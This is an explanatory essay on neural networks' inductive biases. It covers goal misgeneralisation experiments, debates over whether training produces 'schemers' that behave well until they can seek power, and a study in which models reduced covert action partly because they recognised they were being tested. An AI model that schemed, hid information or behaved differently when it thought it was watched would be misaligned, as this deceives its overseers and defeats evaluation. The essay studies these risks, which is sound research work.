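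The studies also differed in tokenization and training settings. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that these choices could have reversed their results, but argue that a real link between ease of learning and the form of human languages should not depend on such details. It is fair to expect this of anyone who uses GPT-2 to explain why languages are as they are. The argument is less reasonable as a claim about networks in general, because seemingly minor settings changed which rule a network learned in the question experiments.

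Other results do not resolve the disagreement. According to Ziv and colleagues, another group extended the 2024 method to more languages in 2025 and reached conclusions similar to Kallini's. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also reports that models learn natural and impossible languages with unequal success. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that there is no agreed measure of how impossible a language is. They consider strong claims on either side premature. That seems right, because the two most detailed studies disagree and used only GPT-2.

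Julie Kallini and Christopher Potts suggest a more modest use for such experiments in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025). Researchers would train models on pairs of languages that differ in one respect, to find out which biases help with learning. The parcel example requires a similar experiment, in which two proposed constraints lead to different results.

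Even a clear result would answer a slightly different question from Chomsky's. In these experiments, the training text shows which rule to learn, and the researchers measure how easily the network learns it. In the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, two rules fit the data and the learner has to choose between them. A network could master a counting rule when the text requires it and still avoid that rule when the text is ambiguous, just as McCoy's tree-structured network avoided the linear rule.

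### Languages that adapted to their learners

The way languages have changed over time may explain children's success in learning them as much as children's own abilities do. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 2008 that languages have adapted to the human brain, because forms that children find hard to learn tend not to survive.

Researchers study this process with models of iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous one's output. Suppose there are two possible languages, A and B, and every learner slightly favours A, giving it a prior probability of 0.6. Half of the learners hear sentences that identify the previous learner's language, and the other half hear only sentences that fit both languages.

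What happens next depends on how learners deal with ambiguity. If they choose at random according to the posterior, those with ambiguous evidence choose A 60 per cent of the time. A chain of speakers then stays with A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and changes from B to A with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the long run, 60 per cent of learners speak A, which is exactly the prior. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that this holds more generally. Write P(h) for the prior probability of language h and P(d|h) for the probability that its speakers produce data d. If the languages in one generation have the same proportions as the prior, then in the next generation the share of language k is

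Σ_d P(k|d) Σ_h P(d|h) P(h) = Σ_d P(k|d) P(d) = P(k).

The proportions no longer change, and under mild conditions every starting point leads to them.

If learners instead always choose the more probable language, everyone with ambiguous evidence chooses A. In each generation, speakers of A replace half the remaining speakers of B, and none change back. After ten generations, B has less than a thousandth of its original share. In the same year, Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths showed how this kind of learning can turn a weak bias into a strong regularity across languages. Piantadosi uses such findings to argue against nativism, since they imply that a universal feature of language need not reflect a strong innate constraint. Ziv and colleagues also note that small differences in ease of learning could grow over generations, so even a faint preference in a network might be relevant to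 explaining human languages.

When children agree on an answer to a question that their evidence leaves open, they tend to be right, because earlier learners with the same biases settled on that answer. Networks learning a human language may benefit from this to the extent that they share children's biases, such as a preference for locality.

The behaviour that a designer wants from a network has not obviously gone through a similar process. Whether a skin lesion is cancerous doesn't depend on what networks can learn easily. Some networks relied on doctors' ink marks, but a marked lesion would not become cancerous even if every network classified it that way. Designers do adapt networks to the task, by keeping the architectures and training data that give good results, but they can select only for behaviour that they test.

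## Whether inductive biases can be used to predict an AI system's goals

Many goals could lead an AI system to behave well in training. Suppose designers reward a household robot for putting used cups in the dishwasher. It might learn to pursue clean cups, a clear table or its owner's approval, and all three earn the same reward until the owner asks it to leave a cup where it is. The training data fit all three goals, just as the ambiguous questions fit both the linear and hierarchical rules, so the robot's inductive biases determine which goal it learns.

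Researchers worry most about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training to gain power later. A schemer would know what its designers wanted and would do it as long as that served some other goal. Some researchers argue that inductive biases make scheming a likely result of training powerful systems, and others that they make it very unlikely.

### Goals that training did not distinguish

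Small agents have shown a simpler version of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. In goal misspecification, by contrast, the designers reward the wrong thing.

In the best-known example, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end as skilfully as before. But when they varied the coin's position in only about 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin.

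The agent learned the intended policy, although many strange policies would also have fitted those few altered levels. This supports the view that once the data rule out the leading wrong answer, a strong bias rules out most of the other alternatives. The RoBERTa results were similar, in that replacing 1 per cent or less of the examples could overturn a preference for surface features. The remedy depends on someone noticing which two goals the training levels fail to distinguish.

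Rohin Shah and colleagues added more examples in the same year. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert that did so. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and kept losing reward.

These experiments are old, and their agents were tiny by current standards. More recent work describes the conditions for failure more exactly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests agents in grid worlds where some levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, a substitute goal that usually leads to the same actions. In two of the three worlds, every training method produced high scores on the levels that do not distinguish the two goals. When agents did badly on the distinguishing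 levels, they were still skilled at pursuing the proxy and scored well by its standard, although training had never rewarded it.

The remedy named in the paper's title is based on regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets on a level and the best reward possible there. Levels where the proxy fails have high regret, so a method that selects high-regret levels will train the agent on more of them, even if they are rare to begin with.

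*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation, and applies the result to honesty. If people train a system to answer questions and their labels are always correct, then giving the correct answer and predicting the label a person would give both perform perfectly in training. The two policies differ only on later questions that people would get wrong. The proof shows that a system may learn the second policy, but it cannot be used to predict how often this will happen, because that depends on the system's inductive biases.

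### A thousand agents in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent reliably chose the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause. They simplified the maze until one training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. They first trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on the other about a fifth of the time, so they counted reaching an object in 80 per cent of the mazes as a full preference for it.

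Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The same training procedure had produced competent agents with opposite preferences.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the way a computer stores colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. A green line looks the same as the yellow training line to an agent that relies on the green grid. In the red grid, the green line has a value of zero and only the gem has a high value. The apparent preference for shape in some agents was therefore largely an arbitrary choice between two grids.

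The explanation is incomplete. In mazes with black backgrounds, agents' choices between a green line and a red line accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between the red line and the gem. Some agents also behaved in ways that no others did. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only 100 agents would have about an 80 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that rare.

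This result is a problem for predicting goals from a general preference such as "colour before shape". The preference appeared in the first experiment but disappeared for many agents when the line changed from red to green. A correct prediction had to describe the agent's input in the terms the agent used, which were not the ones a person would choose.

### The counting argument for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines an argument that does not depend on such details. He imagines rewarding a model for the gold coins it collects within an episode (one run of the training task). Several kinds of model could earn a high reward.

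| Kind of model | What it pursues | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | gold coins in this episode | this is what the designers reward |
| Misgeneralised model | something that goes with coins, such as the end of the level | the two coincide in training |
| Reward seeker | the reward itself | coins bring reward |
| Schemer | almost anything after the episode | good behaviour now helps it pursue that goal later |

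The first three kinds of model need fairly specific goals to do well. A schemer could have any of a vast number of long-term goals, because nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well for now. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well. According to the strict counting argument, this means training will probably produce a schemer.

That conclusion follows only if training is about equally likely to select each individual model, and Carlsmith doubts this. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have eaten Mexican food because he likes it better. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes should give the number of restaurants some weight, but perhaps not treat each restaurant as equally likely.

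Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial probability. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. It also depends on the model planning for the long term, understanding that it is in training, and being right that good behaviour now will protect its goals.

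Even if schemer goals vastly outnumber other goals, training need not produce a schemer. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run has far more steps than that. But this works only if gradient descent favours the non-schemer. By assumption both models earn a high reward, so something else has to count against the schemer, such as the extra computation that scheming requires.

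### Why the same argument predicts overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. To do well on new inputs, a network has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that overfits, fitting the training examples but failing on new ones, can do almost anything on inputs outside the training set. By the parody's reasoning, there are therefore far more overfitted networks, so training should nearly always produce one.

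They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. The 992 examples rule out all but about 10^430,096,561 of them. The share of these that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet trained networks generalise to new sums.

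The parody succeeds against the strict argument if that argument counts functions. The Boolean experiments had already ruled out an even choice among functions. A defender also can't say that networks are unable to represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on everything else.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Giving each of Carlsmith's four kinds of model equal probability makes scheming 25 per cent likely, while giving each individual goal equal probability makes it almost certain. They conclude that the hazy argument fails as well, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps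 0.1 per cent or less.

Carlsmith replied that the hazy argument still holds. Before anyone had trained a neural network, it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously, even though it turned out to be rare. Its rarity may also be weak evidence about scheming. Similarly, if Bob went golfing last week in a city with many more cinemas than golf courses, we learn little about where he eats. The success of neural networks counts against scheming only if it shows that training has a bias that also works against schemers, and Carlsmith asks what that bias is.

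His question exposes a gap in the parody. An overfitted network fails on held-back examples, so ordinary tests can show that training avoids overfitting. A schemer would pass those tests for the same reason it passed training. The evidence that networks generalise therefore shows that one way of counting is wrong, but it does not show whether training produces schemers or training saints, and it cannot by itself justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent.

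Belrose and Pope also question whether there are goals to count. One could describe a frog that snaps at flies as aiming at flies or at small black dots, and they think no hidden fact about the frog decides between these descriptions. In their view, a goal is a convenient summary of behaviour, so training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. This is a fair warning against imagining that training inserts a goal into a separate part of the model. But the practical question remains, because the two descriptions predict different behaviour when someone flicks a black pellet past the frog.

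### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger had presented a counting argument in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He objected to the parody because it counted functions. He argued that one should instead count the programs or weight settings that produce each function, and that a simple function has far more of these than a complex one.

Suppose that programs are 1,000 bits long, and that the first 100 bits are enough to describe a straight line through the data. If the computer ignores the other 900 bits, they can take any values, so 2^900 programs compute this one function. A program that memorises the data might need 600 bits for a table of the training examples. The remaining 400 bits can specify any behaviour on new inputs, which gives 2^400 programs spread over many different functions. The line therefore has 2^500 times as many programs as all of those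 functions combined.

The proofs about large networks with unused units rely on this reasoning. It also answers the parody, because counting programs predicts that networks will generalise. Whether it also predicts scheming depends on what a schemer's program would look like.

Suppose every capable model needs the same knowledge of the world and the same planning procedure, plus 50 bits that specify its goal. Only one setting of those bits produces a training saint. If nearly any setting produces a long-term goal, and every long-term goal leads to good behaviour in training, then almost 2^50 settings produce schemers, about 10^15 times as many as produce training saints.

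The result depends on each assumption. If a schemer needs 60 extra bits of machinery to work out when to behave and when to stop, saints become about 1,000 times as common as schemers. If most settings of the 50 bits produce a confused model with no coherent goal, the count of schemers shrinks. And if the network has no separate place for a goal, the calculation does not apply in this form.

Belrose's main objection was that counting programs reveals little about neural networks, since gradient descent does not sample programs of a given length. Hubinger agreed that the count should use the prior closest to that of real networks. Belrose pointed out that the Gaussian process describing very wide networks is such a prior, but had seen nobody use it to argue for scheming. Hubinger accepted it as the right kind of starting point but said that such low-level properties are hard to connect to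 something like deception.

The corrected argument is therefore valid in form but lacks numbers. Mingard's group could treat a function as a string of labels, but nobody knows how to write "pursues its own goals once it is out of training" that way.

### Whether a schemer would be simpler

If simpler solutions have more programs, the dispute is over which kind of model is simplest. In his talk, Hubinger divides a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure and a goal, and assumes that only the goal differs. A training saint's goal has to describe everything the designers want, while a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal. As designers ask for more complicated behaviour, the saint's goal becomes more complex and the schemer's does not, so at some point the schemer should be simpler.

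"Simple" can mean several things. In his section on simplicity, Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that would do the same job as the network from the number of weights the network itself uses. Program length depends on the programming language, and he sees no reason to assume that the choice of language matters little. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it seems probable, since that would assume the conclusion.

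He then estimates how many weights a schemer could save. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer can't leave the concept out, because it has to understand what its designers want in order to imitate it. Schemers and non-schemers therefore both need weights for the concept, and the only possible saving is in the weights that connect it to the model's actions.

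That saving may be tiny. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts. A 50-bit label can identify any one of them, so at one weight per bit, the schemer saves about 50 weights, or one in twenty billion of the model's weights.

Whether a saving of 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. If a simpler goal helps only because it frees weights for other uses, saving 50 bits in a trillion is negligible. If training behaves like a random draw from a prior in which each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the same 50 bits make the schemer about 10^15 times as probable. Carlsmith finds the first account more compelling, though he notes that the work of Mingard's group would support the second. The simplicity argument works only if the second account is right and the bit count reflects how simple the goal is for this particular network.

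Pretraining affects how easily a model learns different goals. A model that has read a great deal of text about helpful assistants may need very little change to act like one, while an unfamiliar goal may need much more, even if it can be stated in a few words. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, a pretrained model became generally harmful more easily than it learned to be harmful about medicine alone. Anyone arguing that a schemer is simpler therefore has to specify which model they mean and what training it has already had.

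Carlsmith also notes that if training selects very strongly for simple goals and the path training takes does not matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up pursuing as much hydrogen as possible, only because that was the simplest long-term goal available. He doubts this odd prediction. One could reply that concepts used often in training become easier to turn into goals, but the designers' intended goal and the reward are among the concepts used most often, so non-schemers' goals would become easier to learn too.

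Other known biases may make scheming less likely. Hubinger accepts that a schemer is slower, because before each action it has to work out what its designers want and why it should comply. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is free to act. The Boolean results show this bias, but only for changes to single input bits. A cue that looks subtle to a person might be a large difference in a trained model's internal representation, so it is unclear how much this bias would reduce the chance of scheming.

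### The route training takes

All these arguments are based on comparing finished models and leave out how training reaches them. Hubinger treats whether the path matters as an open question. In what he calls a world of low path dependence, similar training runs end at essentially the same simple solution, while in a world of high path dependence, early events determine where a run ends. He cites the Oxford group's comparison of training with random sampling as evidence for low path dependence, and the hundred copies of BERT as evidence for high path dependence. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low.

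Differences between models trained with different random seeds are weaker evidence of path dependence than they seem, because independent samples from a fixed posterior would also differ. Pretraining provides stronger evidence, because changing the starting weights changes which rule a model learns from the same examples.

Hubinger describes how scheming might develop in the path-dependent case. Early in training, a model acquires rough proxies, such as heading for the right-hand side of the screen. It also learns about the world and eventually about its own training, until its understanding of what its designers want is more accurate than its proxies. Gradient descent can then improve its performance in two main ways. It can connect the model's actions to that understanding, or it can extend the proxies into long-term goals, in which case the model will work out that it should behave well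 for now.

Hubinger thinks the second change is easier because the first requires the model to identify exactly whose wishes count, and the model loses some reward with every mistake. This is plausible for an agent that begins with crude proxies and learns everything else later. It is less convincing for a language model that already understands instructions well before it is trained as an assistant, because it might make the connection easily. Hubinger expected pretraining alone not to produce schemers, because predicting text is a simple objective. He was less sure about fine-tuning on human approval.

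### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

The arguments about scheming assume that several goals fit the training data equally well. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that a model might learn the wrong solution even when the data single out the right one. In their view, patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a network, and those structures determine how it generalises. Most current methods for making models behave well, including fine-tuning and learning from human preferences, work by changing the data, so developers influence the internal structure only indirectly.

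Their main mathematical support comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed to analyse models in which many weight settings do the same thing. Suppose a network could learn a complex solution that does exactly what the designers want, or a simpler one that is slightly less accurate. Let Δℓ be the extra average loss of the simple solution. Let Δλ be the amount by which its complexity is lower, where a solution counts as simple if it occupies a broad region of weight space. Leaving out smaller terms, the Bayesian posterior prefers the simple solution as long as

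n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ,

where n is the number of training examples.

For example, if Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and the simple solution is favored until there are about 9,100 examples. If Δλ is 100 instead, it is favored until there are about 117,000. The accurate solution is always favored given enough data, but a simplification can remain favored up to a large number of examples, especially if it fails only on rare inputs and so adds little to the average loss.

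When both solutions fit the data perfectly, Δℓ in the formula is zero, and the simple solution stays favored however much data is added. Its odds grow roughly as n raised to the power Δλ, so if Δλ is 2, ten times as much data multiplies the odds by about 100. On this account, collecting more examples that both solutions fit strengthens the existing preference, and only examples that distinguish the two can reverse it.

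Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a model trained to follow thousands of pages of rules about good conduct. Following the rules exactly may require many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a cruder strategy could produce the same behavior on most training inputs. They also worry about what a model could learn from strong patterns that recur throughout the data. Resources and influence are useful for almost any purpose, so a model might learn to seek them even if no one rewards that directly.

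The theorem describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. The best evidence that it also applies to gradient descent comes from Carroll and colleagues, who in 2025 trained transformers on a regression task given in the prompt. Training first approached a simpler solution that generalised and later moved to a more complex one that memorised, much as the posterior does when n increases. In that experiment, the simpler solution was the one most people would want. The theory predicts when the posterior will favour a simpler solution, but whether that solution is a bad one has to be determined separately, and no one has measured Δλ between an honest model and a scheming one.

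This approach makes a different prediction from the counting argument. If data shape the solution, a misaligned model's goal should reflect strong patterns in its training, such as pleasing the people who rate its answers, rather than being a random draw from all possible long-term goals. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge the view that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers then pushed them to higher pressures, and the resulting accidents made a theory necessary.

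### Studying how language models generalise

Daniel Tan, a researcher who studies how language models generalise, has proposed measuring the behaviour of interest directly. He mostly avoids the term "inductive bias", because it usually refers to much lower-level preferences than a tendency to scheme or to follow a developer's intentions. He prefers the term "generalisation propensities", meaning which of several policies with similar loss a model tends to learn.

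Each of his experiments would train a model on a narrow set of examples and test it for some broader trait. Emergent misalignment is his standard example. Researchers would then change one part of training, for instance by filtering the pretraining text or training the model to have a certain character, and see whether the trait changes. This applies the repeated-training method, with a disambiguating test, to pretrained models and to traits that matter for safety.

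The approach avoids the step where the theoretical arguments fail, which is translating scheming into bits or sensitivity. However, its results may not carry over to other models. In the maze experiments, a change of colour could reverse an apparent preference, and a propensity measured in one model could likewise be specific to that model. A theory of lower-level biases would help researchers judge which results should transfer.

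In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's language models o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert action, such as hiding information from users. The training covered a narrow range of situations. In tests on a much wider range, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so the training generalised well beyond its examples.

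At least two policies fit that result. A model might avoid covert action everywhere, or only when it recognises a test. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert action, while a lack of awareness increased it. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, whereas a coin agent cannot tell that someone has moved the coin to test it. A test meant to distinguish between possible goals works only if the model does not treat it as another training example.
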